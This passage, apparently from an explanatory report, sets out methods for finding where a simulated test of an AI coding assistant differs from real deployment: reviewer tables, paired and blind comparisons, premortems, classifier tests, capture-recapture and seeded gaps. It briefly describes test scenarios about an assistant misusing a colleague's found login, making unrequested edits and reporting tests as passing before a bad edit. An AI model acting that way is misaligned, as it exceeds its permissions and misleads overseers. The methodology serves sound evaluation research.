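When people write their own lists, they tend to include what they have just read about. In another experiment, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had 171 students read four comments about a bicycle, then list the features that matter most in any bicycle. Each student saw one of two sets of comments, which covered different features. On average, students listed 2.25 of the features they had read about and 1.23 of those in the other set. Only the 18 students who knew most about bicycles showed no reliable difference (2.22 against 1.78).

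The reviewers should therefore fill in the deployment column before looking at the test, preferably with an engineer who does the work every day. They should also judge the test soon afterwards. In a 1991 experiment by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Sansone, people read a description of a bicycle that didn't mention its durability. Those who rated its durability a week later gave higher ratings and were more confident in them than those who rated it right away.

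A table doesn't help reviewers notice a gap if it has no row for it, and even experienced institutions leave out important rows. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and sorted the papers' criticisms of language system evaluations into 22 concerns. They examined two checklists for research papers, one from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and one from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The ACL checklist covers eight of the concerns and the NeurIPS checklist covers six, even though they counted a concern as covered if an item addressed any part of it.

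All six of the NeurIPS concerns are also among the ACL's eight, so an author who completed both checklists would not be asked about the other 14. One of those 14 is downstream validity, or whether a better score means that a system is more useful in practice, which is probably the concern closest to the gaps between tests and deployment. Researchers seem to be writing about it less, since it came up in 8.5% of the papers up to 2021 but only 2.5% of those from 2022 to 2024. Dhar and colleagues have written a checklist for the neglected concerns, intended as an aid to reflection rather than a standard.

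People may also leave a form mostly empty. *Evaluation Cards*, the reporting format with an item for settings that a test represents poorly, comes with a website that gathers published information on 635 benchmarks and shows which fields are missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the format calls for. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For tests of agents, the fields for the evaluation's plan and limits were always empty.

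The first of these figures probably makes evaluators look worse than they are. The website fills in its fields automatically from existing databases, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation record, so some of the missing information may exist elsewhere. Still, readers can see a blank field and ask about it, and the firm could copy this feature. The format describes tests in general, so the firm would have to add the column for its own deployment.

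### Closely matched pairs

When a reviewer senses that a simulated session is odd but can't say why, it may help to compare it step by step with a real session that closely resembles it and look for the step that doesn't fit.

Kurtz and Gentner (2013), in *Detecting anomalous features in complex stimuli*, tested whether comparison helps people find errors, using drawings of animal skeletons that each had one wrong bone. Undergraduates found the bone more accurately when a correct skeleton appeared beside the faulty one, and more accurately still when both faced the same way. Students who had trained by comparing skeletons were also better at finding errors in new skeletons shown alone than students who had trained on single ones. If this carries over to transcripts, a few hours of comparing real and simulated sessions could improve a reviewer's later work on single transcripts.

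The layout matters too, though less than having something to compare with. *Spatial Alignment Supports Comparison of Life Science Images* (Simms, Matlen and colleagues, 2023) found that undergraduates comparing skeletons did better when they could look straight across from each bone to its match, without other bones in between. Middle-school students benefited only when the skeletons were in unusual orientations. In a related experiment that Gentner co-authored, accuracy was 90% with the helpful layout and 84% with the unhelpful one. For transcripts, the helpful layout would probably put each pair of corresponding steps, such as the two requests, the two first edits or the two approvals, in its own row.

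Reviewers may also name more useful differences if they begin with what the sessions have in common. Smith and Gentner (2014), in *The Role of Difference-Detection in Learning Contrastive Categories*, gave 152 people recruited online two short passages about feedback systems. In one pair, a tumour produces hormones that make it grow faster, while healthy cells produce chemicals that slow their own growth. The passages differ in many ways, but the key difference is that one process keeps accelerating and the other stabilises itself.

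Of the people who listed similarities before differences, 57% named the key difference, compared with 28% of those who listed only differences. People who named it also averaged higher scores when classifying 16 new examples, 79% against 52% for those who didn't. Smith and Gentner found no sign that listing similarities improved these scores except by helping people name the key difference.

Participants who listed similarities presumably also spent longer on the passages, which may explain part of their advantage. But Gentner and Gunn's students named more differences after looking for common features than after looking for connections, which suggests that the kind of thinking matters as well as the time. The experiment with passages resembles transcript review more than the work on skeletons does, because its materials were text and the important difference was one of several.

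The skeleton experiments provide little evidence on omissions, because people knew that each drawing contained a mistake and every wrong bone had a correct counterpart. An experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues provides some. In it, 83 students read about a car's price and three good features. Those who saw only this car were more likely to consider the listed features important than the omitted ones (1.53 against 0.88, adjusted for the larger number of omitted features). The difference disappeared when students also read about a second car whose description covered the omitted features (1.30 against 1.31). Similarly, a reviewer who sees a real session in which a colleague approves an edit may notice that the test has no such colleague.

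Reviewers can get an unusually close match between simulated and real sessions by having a model continue a real coding session, as Lim and Neo did. Differences between the original sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in their continued sessions' win rates, while the choice of model under test and the scenario explained almost none. If people's judgments vary in a similar way, a reviewer who compares a simulation with an unrelated real session may mostly learn how the two tasks differ. The real sessions should also include some misbehaviour, as Lim and Neo's did, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal which session is the test.

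A convincing session can still be a poor test. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the assistant's own login fails and a colleague's valid login sits in a nearby file. In several runs, the assistant never ran a command that would have revealed the file, so those runs provide no evidence about whether it would misuse the login. Reviewers who compare a pair for realism should therefore ask separately whether the assistant ever had the opportunity the test was meant to provide.

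### Separate lists

People who review the same material often notice different things. Usability researchers, who study where people have trouble using software, call this the evaluator effect. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators separately analysed the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems. All four detected 20% of these, and 46% were each found by only one evaluator.

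We can use these figures to estimate how much one evaluator found. Two or three evaluators must have detected the remaining 34% of the problems. If it was always two, the average evaluator found

(4 × 20 + 2 × 34 + 1 × 46) / 4 = 48.5%

of the 93 problems. If it was always three, the average was 57%. A firm that relied on one evaluator would therefore have missed about half of what the four found together.

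Severe problems were easier to find, but the evaluators still did not all find the same ones. Of the severe problems, 41% were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. A team that kept only problems found by at least two evaluators would have discarded that 22%, so problems on only one reviewer's list deserve a proper look.

Hertzum and Jacobsen's 2001 review of eleven studies, *The evaluator effect*, found the same effect with three common evaluation methods, among both novice and experienced evaluators, and in both simple and complex systems. MeasuringU, a usability research company, reports in its article *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* that agreement between evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. The usual way to calculate agreement is to divide the number of problems that both people found by the number that either found. If one reviewer lists six gaps,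 another lists five, and two gaps are on both lists, they have found nine different gaps in total, so their agreement is 2 / 9, or 22%.

Looking for usability problems in a recorded session is fairly similar to looking for gaps in a transcript, since both involve a long record and no answer key. A usability problem is usually visible in the recording, but a reviewer has to know something about deployment to recognise a gap. Reviewers may therefore agree with each other even less than usability evaluators do, particularly if only some of them have seen the system in real use.

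The usability studies are a good reason to have several reviewers, but the reason to have them write their lists before they talk is mostly common sense. If the test's designer opens the meeting by describing the simulated files, the others may spend the hour on files, and a junior engineer may decide that a worry about approvals isn't worth mentioning. With separate lists, that worry is already written down for the group to discuss.

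It can be hard to tell whether two entries describe the same gap, as when one reviewer writes that the user is too agreeable and another that the user approves every edit. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* compares several studies of agreement and reports that only one defined when two descriptions counted as the same problem. Some of the disagreement in these studies may therefore come from how researchers matched the descriptions. The firm could count two entries as the same gap if one change to the test would close both, and keep the original wording in case the match is wrong.

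Adding more reviewers won't help with a gap that none of them could know about. Four specialists in AI evaluation may all be unaware that a firm's engineers approve one another's edits in a hurry at the end of the day. Replacing one specialist with one of those engineers would probably reveal more than adding a fifth specialist.

### Imagined failure

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. The firm's reviewers might suppose that six months have passed and the firm has withdrawn the assistant after a serious incident. For each explanation, they ask whether the test could have revealed the problem. If it couldn't, the explanation points to a gap, and they add it to the table as a new row.

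*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) compared the explanations people gave for events that were either certain or uncertain, and set either in the past or in the future. People gave longer explanations, with a larger share of reasons that referred to specific events, when they took the outcome as certain, and certainty made more difference than whether the event was past or future. Supporters of this procedure often cite the experiment as evidence that it makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the causes of future outcomes, but the experiment didn't measure whether the explanations were correct.

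The result supports telling reviewers that the deployment has failed, rather than asking them what might go wrong. It suggests that they will give more explanations, and more specific ones, but not that the explanations will be better. A later experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it. Lower confidence is useful if a team was overconfident, but it doesn't show that the team has found the plan's real weaknesses.

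People who imagine a failure may also focus on dramatic ones. A deleted customer database comes to mind more easily than engineers who gradually stop reading the assistant's edits before approving them. The exercise favours gaps that make the assistant look too good in the test, whereas Qodo's tests made Claude Opus 4.5 look too weak. To find gaps like Qodo's, the reviewers could imagine that the firm rejected the assistant and a competitor then used it successfully.

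### Blind review in balanced order

A reviewer who knows which transcript came from the test may find signs of artificiality that they would have overlooked in a real session. The order of the transcripts can also affect the judgment, at least when the judge is a model.

To guard against both problems, someone outside the review removes the labels and obvious identifying details, such as the name of the test server. The reviewers first judge some transcripts one at a time, which shows what they would notice in ordinary work. They then judge pairs, with the test transcript first in half of them. The single judgments need to come first because the pairs teach reviewers what the test looks like. For the same reason, the pairs should use sessions that the reviewers haven't seen.

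A few of the pairs that reviewers compare should contain two real sessions, and the reviewers should know this. People may mistake some real sessions for tests, as Kissane and colleagues' model judge did. If reviewers often call real sessions "too clean", a clean transcript is weak evidence of a gap.

Reviewers should also give a reason for each verdict, as a small check by Lim and Neo illustrates. They had a person read 30 transcripts and check whether the assistant had behaved in particular ways, such as editing files when the user had only asked a question. The person didn't know which model was the assistant or what the model judge had decided, and could answer "can't tell". For two of the behaviours, the person and the judge agreed in all 18 cases that the person could decide, but for the unrequested edits they agreed in only seven of ten.

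All three disagreements arose because the assistant had changed only comments or documentation, and the person didn't count these changes, although they counted under the written instructions. Without the person's reasons, the researchers would have had more trouble telling whether the person had missed the edits or had seen them and considered them unimportant.

Someone looking for gaps could easily do the same thing, by noticing that the scripted user never makes a typo and leaving it out because it seems harmless. The instructions should therefore ask for every difference, and the reviewers should judge importance afterwards. (Lim and Neo's check involved one person and was about the assistant's behaviour, so it can't show how common this is among people who judge realism.)

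Blind review works only for gaps that show up in the text, and a difference in access mode may not show up there. The test's designer can't be a blind reviewer because they would recognise the sessions. Their knowledge is more useful for the table.

### Software that proposes differences

Some gaps appear only when someone compares many sessions. For example, one of Chen and colleagues' simulated customers gave too few contact details. Reading hundreds of transcripts to find such patterns is slow.

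Zhong, Snell and colleagues automated the search for differences between two collections of text in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022). A language model reads samples from both collections and proposes descriptions that are true of one more often than the other, such as "is military-related". A second model checks each description against a larger sample and ranks them by how well they separate the collections. On 54 pairs of collections whose differences people had already described, a version of GPT-3 without special training gave a similar description 7% of the time, while the researchers' best system did so 76% of the time. GPT-3 is very old, so current models can probably do better.

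This approach may be particularly useful for finding what a test omits, because the software also reads the real sessions. It can propose that the real sessions "mention approval by a second person" more often than the test does, which points the reviewer to the omission.

The reviewers still have to confirm each proposal, because some will fit the transcripts only by chance. Suppose the software proposes 50 differences, none real, and the reviewers accept any that pass a statistical test at the usual 5% level. On average, they will accept 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 of them. Checking the proposals on transcripts that the software hasn't read reduces this risk, since a description that fits one sample by accident will usually fail on another.

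Many of the confirmed differences will be trivial, such as the dates on the files or the average length of a reply. The software also needs many real sessions, which a firm may not have before it adopts the assistant and may not be allowed to analyse afterwards. It can find only differences that appear in the text, so the table is still necessary for things like access mode.

### The combined review

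Suppose the firm chooses four reviewers: the test's designer, an engineer from the team that runs the live service, and two people who know nothing about the test. The firm has 200 real sessions from a small trial in which engineers used the assistant and agreed to share their work. It also has 200 simulated sessions with similar tasks.

Before anyone opens the test, all four reviewers work alone for half an hour. They list the features of the deployment that could affect the assistant, then imagine that the firm has withdrawn the assistant and explain why. The engineer writes that a colleague approved a bad edit because the assistant had reported that all the tests passed. The group combines the lists into the rows of a table and fills in the deployment column. The designer fills in the test column last, and it shows that in the test, the script approves its own requests.

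**Blind judgments.** The two reviewers who don't know the test read 12 transcripts one at a time, half of them real. They then judge 14 pairs of new sessions. Twelve pairs contain one real and one simulated session for a similar task, with the simulated one first in six of them, and the other two pairs contain only real sessions. Suppose one reviewer picks the real session in 10 of the 12 mixed pairs. Someone who guessed would get at least 10 right with a probability of

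(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.019,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 10, 11 and 12 right. The reviewer is therefore probably detecting something. A score of 7 out of 12 would be much less informative, because a reviewer who could tell the sessions apart two thirds of the time would often score that low.

In an open comparison, the firm reveals the labels and sets out six of the mixed pairs with matching steps in the same row. Each reviewer separately writes what the sessions in a pair have in common and then how they differ. One reviewer notices that real engineers often reject the first edit and explain what they wanted, whereas the script's first message contains the full request. This reviewer had earlier picked the real session in most of these pairs but had given "tone" as the reason.

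The software reads 100 simulated and 100 real sessions and proposes 30 differences between them. The reviewers then count how many of the other 200 sessions show each proposed behavior. One proposal is that the simulated user approves edits without asking for changes. The reviewers find this in 92 of the 100 remaining simulated sessions and 61 of the 100 remaining real ones.

When the reviewers combine their lists, they merge entries that the same change to the test would resolve. They keep entries that only one person listed, and record who found each gap. For every gap, they write down whether they expect it to make the assistant look better or worse than it is, and what evidence would change their minds. The firm can test the gap in approvals further by having the script reject more edits and checking whether the assistant's success rate falls. It can't safely run a similar test on the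 live service, so the report to the managers has to state that there is no direct evidence about what the assistant would do there.

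## How can reviewers estimate the gaps that nobody listed?

The firm's four reviewers have a combined list of gaps, and the managers will want to know how many are missing from it. Nobody can count unnoticed gaps directly, but four methods provide indirect evidence.

| Method | What the firm does | What it can reveal that the others can't |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | Measures how far the reviewers' separate lists overlap | A rough total, using only lists the reviewers have already written |
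| Classifier test | Trains software to tell test sessions from real ones | That the sessions still differ after reviewers have run out of differences to name |
| Seeded gaps | Secretly adds known gaps to the test and counts how many the reviewers find | Which kinds of gap these reviewers tend to miss |
| Post-release check | Compares written forecasts with what happens | Missed gaps that changed results, even if they left no trace in a transcript |

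The evidence on capture-recapture and seeding comes mostly from studies of people inspecting software documents, and the classifier test comes from statistics. None of the studies below involved people reviewing AI evaluations.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. For example, they catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, then catch some more later. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the biologists probably marked about 40% of all the fish in the lake.

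The same reasoning works for lists of gaps. Suppose reviewer A lists 12 gaps, reviewer B independently lists 10, and 4 gaps are on both lists. Reviewer A found 4 of B's 10 gaps, or 40%. If A also found 40% of all the gaps, there are 12 / 0.4 = 30. In general,

N = n1 × n2 / m,

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of gaps on both, and N is the estimated total. Together, A and B have listed 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 gaps, so the formula implies that 12 more are missing.

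The formula can be inaccurate when the numbers are small, and it gives no answer if the lists don't overlap. The statistician D. G. Chapman proposed a correction that adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result:

(13 × 11) / 5 − 1 = 27.6.

Both versions depend on matching the entries correctly. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) discusses this problem in official statistics, where wrongly linked or unlinked records can bias an estimate. If A and B don't realise that two differently worded entries describe the same gap, m falls from 4 to 3 and the first formula gives 40. If they treat two different gaps as the same, m rises to 5 and the formula gives 24.

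The total, N, also needs a definition, because even trivial differences count as gaps and the full number has no clear limit. N can refer only to gaps that reviewers would think worth recording if they noticed them.

### When reviewers miss the same things

Capture-recapture assumes that every gap is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the firm's test has 40 gaps, 16 easy to find and 24 hard, and that two reviewers work independently.

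| | Easy gaps | Hard gaps | All gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Probability that a given reviewer finds each one | 0.7 | 0.05 | |
| Average number on each reviewer's list | 11.2 | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| Average number on both lists | 7.84 | 0.06 | 7.9 |

With these averages, the formula gives 12.4 × 12.4 / 7.9 = 19.5, and Chapman's correction gives 19.2. Both are less than half the true number. The two lists together contain about 17 gaps, so the firm would conclude that its reviewers had missed two or three, when they had missed 23.

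The estimate is too low because both reviewers found the same easy gaps, and in the formula a large overlap implies that they found nearly everything. This is likely to happen with omissions, such as the missing colleague who approves edits, because both reviewers may overlook them.

If reviewers look for different things, the estimate will be too high instead. Suppose the engineer concentrates on how colleagues approve edits and a specialist in AI evaluation concentrates on system prompts. Their lists of 12 and 10 gaps might share only one, which would produce an estimate of 120. A varied team helps find gaps but makes this estimate less reliable.

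Estimating the easy and hard gaps separately rarely fixes the estimate, because the two reviewers' lists share an average of only 0.06 hard gaps. About 94% of the time, they would have no hard gap in common, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Chapman's correction would avoid this, but if each reviewer had listed one hard gap and the two were different, it would give 3 instead of 24. The reviewers would also have to know which of the gaps they listed were hard to find.

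### Tests on documents with known faults

Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested its accuracy in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, using data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The inspectors had worked alone on documents describing what a program should do, and each document had 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers combined the inspectors' lists to simulate teams of different sizes, then compared the estimates with the true totals.

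With two inspectors, three of the steadier estimators had median errors between −36% and −52%. The simple formula was one of them, at −45%. With three inspectors, the same estimators had median errors between −28% and −34%. Briand and colleagues advise using at least four inspectors unless a firm has evidence that a smaller team works in its setting.

For four or five inspectors, they recommend a jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. The simplest version starts with the number of defects found and adds most of those that only one inspector found, because many such defects suggest that others remain. With k inspectors, D defects found and f defects on only one list, the estimate is

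N = D + f × (k − 1) / k.

Estimators that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16% with four or more inspectors. That is much better, but the firm's gaps may vary more in difficulty than the defects in these documents did. In the example with 40 gaps, four reviewers would find 20.3 on average, and 5.3 of those would appear on only one list. The simple jackknife would give 20.3 + 5.3 × 3/4 = 24.3, which is still far below 40.

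*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* also reports underestimates and attributes them to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that the field needed more experience using these methods in practice.

Briand and colleagues found that, for small teams, multiplying the estimate by a factor learned from earlier reviews did not correct it. For two inspectors, this increased the variance of the jackknife's errors nearly fourfold. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been roughly right became too high.

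El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated 1,000 inspections in each of 48 conditions, always with two inspectors and 30 defects. In one condition, which is close to the example above, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. The median estimate from Chapman's formula in that condition was 53% too low.

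A company might want to repeat any inspection that had found less than 57% of the defects. In this condition, the inspectors found about 41% on average, so another inspection was almost always necessary. Chapman's formula would have led to the right decision only 2% of the time.

El-Emam and Laitenberger nevertheless recommend Chapman's formula for teams of two, because in most conditions it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never repeating an inspection, which is a low standard. Reviewers who look for the same things can reasonably treat a high estimate as a reason to keep looking, but should not treat a low one as a reason to stop.

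Reviewers could also estimate how much they missed. Both papers mention a study in which professional software inspectors estimated their own effectiveness with a median error of zero. But the median error can be zero even when some estimates are far too high and others far too low. Software inspectors may also have learned from defects that were found later, and people who review AI tests may have had much less feedback of this kind.

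### Training software to tell test from deployment

A classifier is a program that learns to sort items into categories. If a classifier can tell the firm's simulated sessions from its real ones, the two must differ in some way, whether or not anyone has noticed how. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure, which the firm could apply to its 200 simulated and 200 real sessions:

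1. Label each session "test" or "real".
2. Shuffle the sessions and set half of them aside.
3. Train the classifier on the other half.
4. Have it label the sessions it hasn't seen, and count how many it gets right.
5. Compare the result with chance.

If the two kinds of session didn't differ, the classifier would get about 50% right. With 200 sessions set aside, the standard error would be √(0.25 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so a score above about 56% would be unlikely by chance.

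The firm should use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the classifier's accuracy on simulated sessions and its accuracy on real ones. With 900 real sessions and 100 simulated ones, a classifier that labeled every session "real" would have an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Balanced accuracy also gives a minimum value for the total variation distance between the two kinds of session. In words, this distance is the smallest share of test sessions that the firm would have to change for them to have the same mix of features as real ones. It is 0 if the two kinds are the same and 1 if they have no overlap. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, show that if the balanced accuracy is a, then

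total variation distance ≥ 2a − 1.

For example, suppose the classifier labels 85% of the simulated sessions and 25% of the real ones "test". The firm would have to change at least 60% of the simulated sessions to bring 85% down to 25%, so the distance is at least 0.6. The classifier correctly labels 85% of the simulated sessions and 75% of the real ones, so its balanced accuracy is 80%, and 2 × 0.8 − 1 is also 0.6. With 100 sessions of each kind set aside, Michel and Näf's allowance for chance would lower the minimum to about 0.51, at 95% confidence.

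This is only a minimum, because a better classifier might find a larger difference. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses the same inequality to check how closely artificial data resemble real data. If several good classifiers give a low minimum, the two sets are probably similar, but a low minimum from one weak classifier is poor evidence of similarity.

Rare differences are especially easy to miss. Michel and Näf simulated two collections that were identical except that 1% of one came from a different source. With 10,000 items from each, a classifier using the ordinary 50% cut-off did no better than chance. When they counted only its more confident answers, it picked out 75 items from the mixed collection and 13 from the other, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0009). If a service is failing during 1% of the firm's real sessions, a sample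 of 200 would include only about two such sessions. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes classifier tests as poorly suited to small data sets, partly because some of the data must be used for training.

A single trivial gap can make the distance large. If every simulated session has files dated 2031 and no real session does, the distance is 1. The firm should therefore remove or correct every difference on its list, train a new classifier and test it on new sessions. If the new classifier still does much better than chance, there is probably at least one difference nobody has listed.

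The result shows only that a difference exists. The firm's reviewers could start by examining the items the classifier labelled most confidently and the features it relied on most, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest. They would still have to work out what the difference was and whether it mattered.

A score near 50% is reassuring only about gaps that would show up in the transcripts. If neither set of transcripts records how carefully a colleague read an edit before approving it, no classifier can detect that the real approvals were careless.

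### Adding gaps on purpose

The firm can also add known gaps to the test and count how many its reviewers find. Someone outside the review might shorten the assistant's time limit, change the format of a tool's output, or delete a reminder that the real product inserts. The reviewers should know that the test may contain such changes, but not what they are. The firm undoes the changes before using the test.

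Briand and colleagues trace this idea to Harlan Mills, who proposed it for software in 1972. Suppose the reviewers find 6 of 10 seeded gaps and 18 genuine ones. If they find genuine gaps at the same 60% rate, there are 18 / 0.6 = 30 genuine gaps in total. Ten seeds are too few for a precise estimate. Finding 6 of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so the total could be from about 20 to 70.

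The main objection to seeding is that seeded faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite Musa and colleagues, who argued that this was true of software and made estimates from seeding inaccurate. Reviewers therefore probably find a larger share of seeded gaps than of genuine ones.

Gaps that earlier reviewers missed would make better seeds. In two of the NASA documents, researchers put back defects that had been found later in development so they could use them in the experiment. The firm could reuse gaps that were discovered when one of its earlier tools failed.

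Seeding is most informative when the firm reports the results by kind of gap. If the reviewers find all five seeded flaws that are visible in the text but only one of five omissions, the overall rate of 60% does not show that they missed most of the omissions. The firm could also measure whether a table with columns for test and deployment helps people find gaps, by giving two groups of reviewers the same seeded test and asking only one group to fill in the table.

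But people can seed only the gaps they think of. If nobody at the firm knows that the consumer app handles long sessions differently from the API, nobody will seed that gap, and the reviewers' success rate won't measure whether they would notice it.

### Comparing forecasts with what happens

After release, the firm can discover gaps that neither its reviewers nor the person who chose the seeds had thought of. To do this, it first has to write down a forecast range and keep the reviewers' original list. For example, it might forecast that between 70% and 80% of the assistant's edits will pass its automatic checks. If only 60% of the first 5,000 edits pass, chance can't reasonably explain the shortfall.

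The firm then looks for the cause and checks whether it was on the list. If it was, the reviewers noticed the gap but underestimated its effect; otherwise, they missed it. The number of missed gaps found this way is a minimum, because others may not have affected anything the firm measures.

Williams and colleagues came to suspect their simulation software in this way, after comparing their forecasts with ChatGPT's actual behaviour.

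A mismatch can also come from a change made after the test, such as an update to the vendor's servers, so the firm should record when each difference began before blaming the reviewers. Even an accurate forecast can be misleading if the effects of two gaps cancel out. Separate forecasts for different kinds of work would make this easier to spot.

Estimating the rate of rare failures takes far more data. If the firm sees no serious incident in its first 1,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because a rate of 0.3% would produce no incidents in 1,000 sessions about 5% of the time. If each of the 500 engineers then started ten sessions a day, that rate would mean 15 serious incidents a day. This is a good reason for the firm to begin with a small group of engineers and add more gradually.
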